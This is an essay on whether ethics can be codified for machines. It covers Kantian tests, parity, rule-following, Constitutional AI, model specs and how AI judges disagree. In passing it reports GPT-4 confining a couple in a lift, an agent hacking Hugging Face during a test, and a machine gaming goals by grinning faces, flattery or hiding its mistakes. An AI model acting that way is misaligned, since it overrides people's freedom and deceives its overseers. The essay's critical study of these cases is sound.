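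Kim and colleagues regard this as one of the better attempts to avoid inferring what people ought to do from what they do, but they doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough. Experts disagree, and irrelevant details of a case can sway them much like anyone else. Nobody can check whether experts tend to be right without an independent standard, and anyone who had that standard could program it directly. This is a fair objection to treating the learned rule as correct, but it matters less if the aim is to find out what a group of experts already agree on.

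The learned rule is short, and a doctor could read and dispute it. But it does not codify even this small part of ethics in the strict sense, because somebody still has to decide whether a frightened patient's refusal is "fully autonomous", and that is already partly a moral judgement. The program learned how to combine the ethicists' judgements about each duty, but not how to make those judgements itself.

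### Deriving a test and checking it against the facts

In the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* version of *Taking Principles Seriously*, the same three researchers, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), instead take their principles from moral philosophy and use observation only to find out whether an action meets them. They write each decision as an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. From the plan and a principle, they derive a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical.

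Their first principle comes from Kant. An agent must be able to believe, rationally, that her reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted on them. For an agent $a$ with reasons $C$ and action $A$, the test is

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that", $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)$ means that $x$ takes the reasons $C$ to justify doing $A$. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole watches for those reasons, shops would improve their security and he could not get away with it. The test proposition is false, so the theft is wrong. Researchers could support that finding by asking shopkeepers what they would do if theft became common. An ambulance driver who used the siren on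 every trip to save time would also fail the test if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

The test handles some queue cases rather well. "I want to be served sooner, and pushing in will get me served sooner" fails, because pushing in would gain nobody anything if everyone did it. "I have already queued and only need a clean spoon" passes, because few people drop their spoons. Like any test of this kind, it depends heavily on how the agent describes her reasons. Kim and colleagues require these reasons to be the most general conditions that she thinks justify the act, but a machine would have to work out what those are.

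Their second principle requires an agent to choose the action that she can rationally believe will produce the most benefit overall, so other people's expectations matter. In some countries drivers pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap, and the traffic makes room. Elsewhere nobody expects this, and it could cause a crash. The principle therefore permits the manoeuvre only where drivers expect it. An observed social norm affects the verdict but is not the source of the principle. This would suit someone who thinks that norms depend on shared expectations but that not every norm is justified.

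A third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that are inconsistent with other people's ethical plans. Applying it to driving exposes a weakness. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking passes the test because the driver behind might avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because it is inconsistent with the pedestrian's survival. Since only braking passes, Kim and colleagues see no need to compare the consequences. The verdict would apparently be the same if braking had a 99% chance of causing a fatal crash with the car behind, because the test depends only on what is possible.

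The formal notation also makes the proposal look closer to a working machine than it is. Kim and colleagues use the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, but define no rules of deduction for it. They do not claim that their list of three principles is complete. They also say that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions would have to consist of if–then rules, so the method does not apply directly to a language model.

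### Options that no single scale ranks

Some philosophers think values have a structure that certain formal methods cannot represent. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose a woman can leave her savings to a hospice or to a youth club, and after careful thought she finds neither gift better. Now somebody adds one armchair to what the hospice would get. The small-improvement argument goes like this:

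1. Neither the hospice nor the club is the better choice.
2. The hospice with the armchair is better than the hospice without it.
3. The hospice with the armchair is still not better than the club.
4. If the hospice and the club were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. They are therefore not equally good.

A single numerical scale cannot represent this. If $v$ scores each option and the higher score is always better, the first step means $v(\text{hospice}) = v(\text{club})$. By the second step, the option with the armchair then scores higher than both, which contradicts the third.

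The problem also affects the reward models that developers train on human preferences. Suppose people choose the hospice over the club 50% of the time, but choose the hospice with the armchair over the plain hospice 95% of the time, since the armchair is simply a bonus. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the hospice and the club equal scores because of the 50% split, and scores the hospice with the armchair about 2.9 points higher than the plain hospice. It must therefore predict that people will also choose the hospice with the armchair over the club 95% of the time. Real donors would presumably stay much closer to 50%.

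The argument's third step can be explained in other ways. Perhaps one gift is better and the woman cannot tell which. Chang replies that the same pattern appears when someone judges which of two very different drinks tastes better to her now, even though she doesn't seem to lack any information. John Broome has argued instead that "better" is vague, like "bald". Chang answers that people can settle a vague case by arbitrarily making the word more precise, but a court should not decide where a child will live that way. Philosophers still disagree about whether these replies succeed, but on any of these explanations a single exact score misdescribes the woman's judgement.

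A computer does not have to use a single score, though. It can try a range of weights and count one option as better only if it scores higher at every weight. Suppose the hospice scores 9 for relieving suffering and 4 for creating opportunities, the club scores 4 and 9, and the armchair raises the hospice's 9 to 9.1. Let the weight on relieving suffering be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on opportunities. The hospice and the club both total between 6 and 7 points, but the club scores higher at 0.4 and the hospice at 0.6, so neither counts as better. With the armchair, the hospice totals between 6.04 and 7.06. It is now better than the hospice without the armchair, but still not better than the club, which scores higher at 0.4.

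This may not capture Chang's notion of parity exactly, but it reproduces the pattern with a few lines of arithmetic. Her argument is therefore a reason to avoid single scales, not to think that values cannot be formalised. She wants machines to recognise such cases and hand them to people, who can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. If she is right about commitment, even a machine that predicted the woman's choice perfectly could not make it for her.

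### Decisions that take too long

A rule can be exact and still take too long to apply. The lunch example had two defaults and four sets to check. With $n$ defaults there are $2^n$ sets, so 80 defaults give about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would take about 38 million years. Better methods skip most of the sets, but for many problems of this type no known method is fast in every case.

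Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, studies how computing resources enable and constrain ethical decisions. He finds that most of the problems posed by theories based on consequences, duties and virtues can become intractable, and that replacing one theory with another does not generally remove the difficulty. Consequences multiply with each step an agent looks ahead, and duties become harder to reconcile as their number grows.

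Complexity results of this kind usually concern the worst case. They imply that no practical machine could find the best answer to every problem that arises under a demanding theory, but they don't imply that it would struggle with simple cases, such as whether to save a drowning man. People also have limited time and memory, and they manage with habits, rules of thumb and answers that are good enough. Complexity is a reason to be suspicious of any theory that requires an agent, human or artificial, to calculate the best action every time.

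Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes the stronger claim that machines that have inferred their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. He relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. In his example, a drone is on its way to bomb enemy aircraft, with instructions to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target, and the drone has to decide again. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone's program will reach a decision, and argues that Turing's result makes such a checker impossible. The drone might go on calculating for ever and bomb the civilians because it never finished. He argues that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision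 in every situation, so the drone is not one.

Turing's result rules out a checker that works for all programs, but programmers can still prove that a particular program stops, and they routinely do. A program that compares two options in a fixed number of steps always stops, as does a neural network that makes one pass through a fixed number of calculations. A language model could in principle produce text indefinitely, but developers can limit the length of its output. Passamonti points out that nobody can read the knowledge inside a trained system. This makes the system's decisions hard to predict, which is a serious worry, but it does not cast doubt on whether the system will stop.

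The drone also has a deadline, and Passamonti himself requires a moral agent to decide within the time available. The designers therefore need to know only whether the program will answer within, say, two seconds, which they can check for any program by running it for that long. They can add a timer that aborts the mission if no answer has come by then. In doing so, they would make the same moral choice about how to handle doubt as a pilot who follows the rule "if in doubt, don't fire", though Passamonti might object that aborting by default is not really deciding.

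Passamonti says that a human operator in this position "would always decide on a new action". He gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze or hesitate until it is too late. If a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, then no general checker could guarantee that every possible human deliberation would end, and by his standard people would not be moral agents either. There would be an important difference between people and machines if a computer could not reproduce what a brain does, but the halting problem does not establish that. Passamonti also accepts that the drone may be able to make many of its decisions, and objects only that nobody can be absolutely certain beforehand that it will make all of them, but no army has that certainty about its pilots either.

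## Why written rules need shared judgement to apply them

A program can derive "rescue Max" from "Max is drowning", but someone or something first has to judge that what Max is doing in the canal counts as drowning. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no rule can fully replace this judgement. A second rule for applying the first would itself need applying, which starts a regress like the one Gilbert Ryle described.

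### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned this point into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

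Her past answers fit both operations. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus all along, her answer of 125 is a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she didn't mean quus.

She could say that she learned a method, which is to count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, and then count the whole heap. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap from two smaller ones and either had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She could also say that she would have answered 125 if asked earlier. Kripke objects that this describes what she would do and not what she should do, because if she tends to forget to carry, the answers she gets that way are still wrong.

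A learner who has seen 24 of a table's 25 verdicts doesn't know which verdict belongs in the last row. Kripke's sceptic goes further and doubts that anything about the woman makes one answer correct.

Kripke found a reply in Wittgenstein that appeals to other people. They check the woman's sums, correct her when she says 5, and treat her as meaning "plus" as long as her answers generally agree with theirs. On this view, applying a rule correctly depends on a community's practice, much as the norm about queues does. But the community has also done only a finite number of sums. If everyone answered 5, it is unclear whether the view would make 5 correct or allow that everyone was wrong. Intersubjectivists face the same difficulty when a society agrees on an injustice.

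Many philosophers reject Kripke's reading. John McDowell thinks Wittgenstein was attacking the assumption that understanding a rule always means choosing an interpretation of it. On his view, people with the right training usually apply a rule without interpreting it first. On both readings, people who apply a rule in the same way rely on something they share besides its wording.

### Vehicles in the park

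In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called the way general words leave such cases unsettled "open texture", a term he took from Friedrich Waismann.

His explanation was that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. The people who banned cars to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's pleasure in an electric toy car. When one turns up, somebody has to make that choice, because the rule's wording does not settle it. Lon Fuller replied that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. A working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but the rule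 may not be meant to exclude it.

Kripke's sceptic questions every application of a rule, even the easy ones. Hart thought that rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. Hart's view is more useful to a developer, because she can investigate how many cases are doubtful and whether a machine handles them as people would.

Neither argument implies that there are no moral principles. Particularists claim that no finite set of principles yields every correct verdict. Even if a set did, Wittgenstein's point would still apply, because someone would have to recognise what counts as harm or consent. His point also applies to addition, and nobody concludes from it that arithmetic has no principles. Conversely, particularism could be true even if every word had a sharp meaning. Suppose a park replaced its ban on vehicles, which may be right but is unclear, with a ban on "anything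 with a wheel more than 20 centimetres across". Anyone with a ruler could apply the new rule, but it would wrongly exclude most wheelchairs.

### The flying wedge

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) apply Wittgenstein's point to AI. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, so a resourceful machine may find a valid one that its makers would never approve of. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine with the goal of making people happy works out that it should make them smile and paralyses their faces into a grin. They add that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world; a program that plays only Go can surprise people without hurting them.

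Badea and Artus's main example comes from American football. Players invented the flying wedge, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited it, and it was very effective. It was also dangerous and dull, so the authorities banned it. Badea and Artus argue that the game exists to encourage qualities such as skill and creativity, which do not appear in its rules. They say that adding the rule "always interpret the rules artistically" would not help, because players would have to interpret that too. They conclude that the values guiding interpretation cannot themselves be written as rules.

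This conclusion is too strong. People can write "play should reward skill more than brute force", and officials could use that sentence to decide whether to ban a new tactic. They would need judgement to apply it, but people need judgement to apply any written rule, including the offside rule. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that values are harder to write down than rules. The unlimited number of possible tactics doesn't give one either, since a short rule can cover unlimited cases, as the rule for addition does.

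The wedge is also a doubtful example of misinterpretation. The players seem to have understood the rules, but the rules had a gap. Badea and Artus are more convincing when they suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued the open, skilful game until the wedge threatened it. If so, they could have written that value into the rules only afterwards.

Their own proposal depends on representing values in some way. They want designers to build explicit values into a machine's reasoning and rank them by importance, and they accept that any program has to start from symbols. They also suggest "relational values" such as being trusted, which a machine can measure by asking people. This reintroduces other people's reactions, as the community view would recommend. But the smile problem also returns, because a machine could win trust by flattering people or hiding its mistakes.

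### How a constitution enters training

Developers now give language models long written documents and train them to act accordingly. The method comes from Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced it in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Developers usually write the principles, though some projects have asked the public to draft them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the training that follows:

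1. Developers train a model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests.
2. They give it prompts that invite harmful responses and collect what it produces.
3. A copy of the model criticises each response in the light of one principle, which the program picks at random.
4. The model revises its response to meet the criticism. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat with other principles.
5. Developers train a new model on the revised responses, along with ordinary helpful ones.
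6. The new model produces pairs of responses, and a model judges which of each pair better fits a randomly chosen principle.
7. Developers use these judgements for reinforcement learning, in place of human rankings.

Suppose a user asks how to fake a fainting fit to get to the front of a pharmacy queue. One of the original principles told the model to avoid responses that "encourage or support illegal, violent, or unethical behavior". The principle doesn't settle whether the trick is unethical if the user urgently needs medicine. The model settles that in steps 3 and 6, and its interpretation of the principle shapes the next model. He and colleagues add that the method does not explicitly check whether the chosen principle applies to the case.

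*Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise observes that when principles conflict or are too vague, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion in how to apply them.

### Rules and judgement in the current documents

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), contrasts guiding a model by clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement. Anthropic said in its announcement that it wants models to understand the reasons for what it asks, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. It accepts that rules can make a model more predictable, and it kept some, including a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

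Claude's constitution still plays a direct part in training. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses it to write conversations where it might be relevant and to rank possible responses. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, notes that many parts state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, but that definitions, examples and an order of priorities help in interpreting them.

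OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a few hard rules that nobody using a model can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. The company compares the document to a constitution that needs case law, because no text can anticipate every case. It also doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Going by the dates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and later news reports, the company revised the text at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

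The revision of 29 October 2026 organised the Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains this as understanding what people want and value instead of following their instructions literally. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives examples. If a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse then asks for a chocolate fondant, it should check once and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all. Another user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family.

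Most people would probably understand both instructions this way without having heard of the Model Spec. The new version also relies openly on norms it does not list. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on following the relevant social norms and drops most of the detailed style instructions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's five values as rules of action and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He also complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

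OpenAI's tests show that a reader of its Model Spec may need help applying it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test prompts and had a model grade the responses. The grader received the whole Model Spec, which should in theory have been enough, but it graded more accurately when each prompt came with a short note on what compliance meant in that case. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. According to the note, only a single haiku complies. With such notes, the grader rated the tested models compliant on 72% to 89% of the prompts.

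### One text, several readings

Two studies from 2025 measured how much models differ when they apply the same text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which two of the values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies responded to more than 300,000 such requests, and a model scored each response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each of the two values. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

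The companies train their models on different documents, so that figure does not measure different readings of one text. A test that used three models as judges provides a better measure. Each judge received the complete Model Spec of the time, a request and a response from an OpenAI model, and decided whether the response complied. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, compared with about 51% if each had flagged responses at random at its own rate. The three judges' overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

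In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge, o3, found nothing false in it. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged that omitting well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The judges had the same facts but differed over what "factually accurate" covers, much as people might differ over whether a toy car is a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to such differences, not to oversights.

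They also found requests for which no response seemed to comply. Under the Model Spec, models had to assume that users had good intentions and avoid helping with harm, so when a dangerous request might have come from a genuine researcher, both helping and refusing could break a principle. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of those where these models disagreed most. Such failures may come from a contradiction in the text or from faults that the five models share.

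Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about everyday ones. A study by He and colleagues used real conversations instead. It adapted 56 rules from Claude's earlier constitution and asked five smaller, openly available models whether responses complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. For "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. This criterion is strict. Even if each judge independently departed from a common verdict only 13% of the time, about half the cases would have a dissenter.

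He and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from the law. Courts use principles of interpretation, such as keeping to the literal text or looking to a law's purpose. The researchers wrote 12 instructions of this kind and gave all five judges the same one. They measured disagreement by entropy, where $p_y$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Entropy, which measures disagreement among the judges, is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges had none of the instructions being tested. Agreement increased under many of the instructions for some rules and under only a few for others. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgements more consistent.

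The instruction about how to interpret rules helped, although it is itself a rule to interpret and Wittgenstein's regress might suggest that it could not. A text can rule out some misreadings that these readers would otherwise have adopted without ruling out every possible one. But the experiment measured only consistency, so five judges who all read a rule too literally would still have an entropy of 0.

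### Readers who already know the practice

One could reply to Badea and Artus that a language model never has to interpret a rule without context. By the time developers train it on a constitution, it has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which people argue about loopholes, explain what they meant and accuse each other of missing the point. A model with that background is unlikely to treat paralysing people's faces as a way to make them happy. If the community view is right, it also makes sense for a machine to learn from a record of how people apply rules.

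The reply is a good answer to the claim that machines must misread rules because rules need interpreting, but it does not show that machines will read them well. He and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. A couple who did not seem to know about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and released them only when it judged that holding them longer would do more harm than good. This was a single conversation with a model that is now old, but GPT-4 had presumably learned from plenty of text about why people may not imprison each other.

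People also interpret rules differently. Some keep to the letter of a rule and others look to its purpose, and a model could learn both approaches from what they write. The five judges in the study usually favoured broad readings, but how strongly depended on the model and the rule. People did not judge the same cases in either study, so the results do not show that models disagree more than people would.

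On the community view, it also matters that other people can correct a reader. A judge who misreads a statute may face an appeal, but in constitutional training a copy of the model does much of the checking. If the model and its copy share a misreading, training will reinforce it, just as a community in which everyone said "quus" would never correct anyone. Developers can bring people back into the checking. Guo and Wolfe had people label sample responses as compliant or not, then investigated the cases where a grading note led to a different verdict from theirs.

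A model may also interpret a rule correctly and still break it. CNA reports that the October revision followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment, after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Better interpretation would not prevent such an attack if the agent had already identified it as unwanted and carried it out anyway.

Even if a model interpreted rules exactly as people do, there would sometimes be no established practice for it to follow. When a delivery robot enters a park for the first time, visitors may disagree about whether the ban on vehicles covers it. The model could predict what they will eventually decide, but until they do, there is no settled answer for the prediction to match.

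## Whether an unstated moral pattern can be learned from examples

Where people have a settled practice, a machine might learn it from their verdicts even if nobody can write it down. The verdicts must follow a pattern that the machine can find in its description of the cases, whether that is a list of features, a photograph or a paragraph of text. Some philosophers doubt that moral words follow any such pattern.

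### Cruelty and the outsider

Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain, but isn't being cruel. Margaret Little, who gives these examples, thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept, meaning that it both describes an act and evaluates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "courageous" and "tactful" as other examples and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "right" and "bad", which convey very little about what an act is like.

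Shapelessness is the claim that the things a moral word applies to share no feature that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. The idea is usually traced to John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), which attacks the view that a word such as "courageous" picks out a kind of act in neutral terms and then adds approval. Allan Gibbard later illustrated that view with an invented tribe, the Kumi, who call killing an outsider in the face of danger "gopa", and glory in it. A visitor appalled by the killings could still learn when to say "gopa".

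McDowell argued that if every moral word worked like this, an outsider could always learn which acts a community would call courageous without trying to understand why its members admired them, and he saw no reason to believe that she could. Suppose she decides that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in a conflict. Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, imagines someone who wants to read in peace in a hospital room full of crying babies and is determined enough to slap each of them. This fits her definition, but nobody would call it courageous. The outsider could add "to an appropriate degree", but she would need the community's values to tell what was appropriate.

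McDowell concluded only that there "may be no way" to group the acts in non-moral terms. Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against shapelessness, and finds no direct argument for the thesis in the literature. The example of the slapped babies refutes one short definition of courage, but it is poor evidence about definitions with ten thousand clauses, which no outsider would try to write but a machine might in effect learn.

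### Why there might have to be a pattern

The argument that people could not learn moral words unless right acts shared a pattern comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
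3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people picked up from the examples.
4. Moral words apply to things because of what those things are like in non-moral terms.
5. The acts that a moral word applies to therefore share a non-moral pattern, which may be enormously complex.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith illustrate the fourth step with a broken promise. Someone hears that a man broke his promise and thinks he acted wrongly. She changes her mind when she learns that he had to break it to save a life, then changes it back when she learns that many more people died as a result. Each time, a new non-moral fact changes her verdict. People also argue about morality by comparing non-moral facts. Those who oppose contraception because it is unnatural, for instance, have to explain why they do not oppose spectacles.

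The pattern may be a set of alternative features rather than one feature that every example shares. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that tennis, baseball and board games seem to have nothing in common except being games, though each resembles some of the others. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if every game has at least one of the features $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$, then "$F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$" is a pattern. Tsu accepts that such a pattern would be more informative than a list of games, but says nobody has shown that such features exist.

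Jay Garfield objected that human beings have limited minds, so any pattern they learned would have to be short and clear, and somebody should have been able to state it by now. No one has managed this even for the word "game". The objection assumes that people can state whatever they can learn. There is good reason to doubt this, since people recognise faces and put English adjectives in the right order without being able to say how. Tsu makes the fairer demand that Jackson, Pettit and Smith explain how anyone learns a pattern too complex to state. Machine learning now provides one possible account, since a trained program can recognise things by a pattern that nobody has put into words. People may not learn in the same way, but such learning is no longer mysterious. Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* gives a more social explanation, in which people teach one another and treat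 a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake.

Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn from typical examples, or prototypes, even if the examples share no feature. He draws on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects were quicker to identify robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds.

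A concept organised around a prototype may have no short definition, but a program can still apply it. The program can store a description of a typical bird, measure how far a new animal is from it, and accept any animal that is close enough. This procedure is computable even if no single feature is common to all birds. Programs can also handle defaults such as "birds fly", which Tsu offers as a further alternative. John Horty's logic already lets a program conclude that a bird flies and withdraw that conclusion if the bird is a penguin. A program that uses prototypes still needs a way to measure distance, however, and the idea of a prototype doesn't determine which one it should use.

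Tsu's defence of shapelessness uses the example of "jade", a word people consistently apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern that doesn't help with codifying anything. That seems right about codifying, but a learner could easily pick up the pattern from labelled samples of both minerals. Tsu also observes that the two minerals are similar on some measures and dissimilar on others, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith never specify a measure. This point matters more for a machine, because a learner with an unsuitable measure will group the wrong things together. Tsu concludes only that shapelessness remains a live option.

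### Tin openers, old trees and selfish people

Väyrynen accepts that no non-moral description seems to fully capture words like "cruel", but he doubts that this has much to do with morality. "Painful" and "horse" are also hard to define without relying on the concepts themselves, and few people draw conclusions about ethics from that. McNaughton and Rawling give another non-moral example in *Naturalism and Normativity*. Tin openers are physical objects, but physics has no category that contains all of them and nothing else.

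Programs can still learn to recognise tin openers. They are one of the 1,000 categories in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and image-recognition programs learn the category using only the brightness and colour of each pixel. Such a program would probably fail on a tin opener of a completely new design, which a person could identify by working out what it was for. A machine might likewise learn to recognise the usual kinds of cruelty but miss a new kind, if recognising it required understanding what makes cruelty bad. McDowell's outsider may judge many cases correctly after learning from examples and still make mistakes that no insider would.

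Context is another reason why a word can look shapeless when it is not. People call a bumblebee old at 60 days and a redwood young at 100 years, so a learner given only ages would find no cut-off that fitted both. If it were also given the species, it could find a cut-off for each. Väyrynen argues that many moral words depend on context in a similar way. If the context settles how much of other people's happiness a person may sacrifice for a smaller amount of her own, "selfish" applies to everyone who sacrifices more. He does not claim that context explains every case of apparent shapelessness. But a developer who pools verdicts from a hospital, a school and a football match, without recording the source of each, could easily make three fairly regular practices look shapeless.

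A language model is also an unusual outsider, because much of its training text uses moral words. If the model applied "cruel" correctly to new stories, that would not show that anyone could learn the word from non-moral descriptions alone, though for most practical purposes this wouldn't matter.

### How many examples a pattern needs

A pattern can exist and still be impossible to learn from any realistic number of examples. Suppose ten yes-or-no features capture everything relevant to whether someone may go to the front of a queue. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of case, and $2^{1024}$ possible rules for deciding which of them justify going to the front. If people's verdicts are settled, one of those rules matches them, and the learner has to find that rule or one close to it.

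A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough. Take a rule that gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with $m$ randomly chosen examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is never more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the learner is considering a set $H$ of rules, the chance that any bad rule in the set survives is therefore at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, where $|H|$ is the number of rules. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

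$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of learning a rule that is right in at least 95% of new cases. The number of examples needed depends on the set of rules the learner can choose from.

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One list of conditions joined by "and" | $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ | 280 |
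| Up to four such lists joined by "or" | at most $3^{40}$ | 939 |
| Every possible rule | $2^{1024}$ | 14,256 |

One of the simplest rules might be "she may go to the front if she has already queued and is not buying anything". There are $3^{10}$ such rules because a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the ten features. Joining these rules with "or" gives patterns of the kind that Jackson, Pettit and Smith had in mind for games, and each extra rule adds about 220 to the number of examples needed. A complex pattern may therefore still be learnable, but only from more examples.

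A learner that considers every rule needs more examples than there are kinds of case. It would do better to ask about all 1,024 kinds and memorise the answers, because the verdicts it has seen give it no information about the rest. After it has seen 1,000 different kinds of case, $2^{24}$ rules (nearly 17 million) still fit, and exactly half of them give the verdict "yes" for each remaining kind. The bound is a guarantee and often requires more examples than necessary. If all kinds of case were equally common, a learner that memorised what it saw and guessed the rest would need about 2,360 random examples to be right 95% of the time on average, and it still would have learned nothing about the cases it had not seen.

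Adding features makes the contrast much greater. With the twenty features in the larger queue table described earlier, the learner limited to simple rules needs 500 examples, while the unrestricted learner needs about 14.5 million.

The bound assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, that every example has the correct verdict, and that the learner can find a rule that fits every example. The second assumption will often be false for moral verdicts, since people disagree and make mistakes. A version of the bound without the first two assumptions requires about 2,900 examples for the simplest kind of rule. It guarantees only that each rule's error rate on the examples is within five percentage points of its true error rate, so the learner can pick a rule nearly as good as the best one it considers.

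The examples must also be independent random draws from the same mix of cases that the machine will meet later. If the machine was trained on queues of human customers, the guarantee doesn't extend to queues of robots. The bound also counts all errors equally, so a rule can meet it and still make the errors that matter most. If one customer in a thousand faints, a rule could be right 99.9% of the time and still send every fainting customer to the back of the queue.

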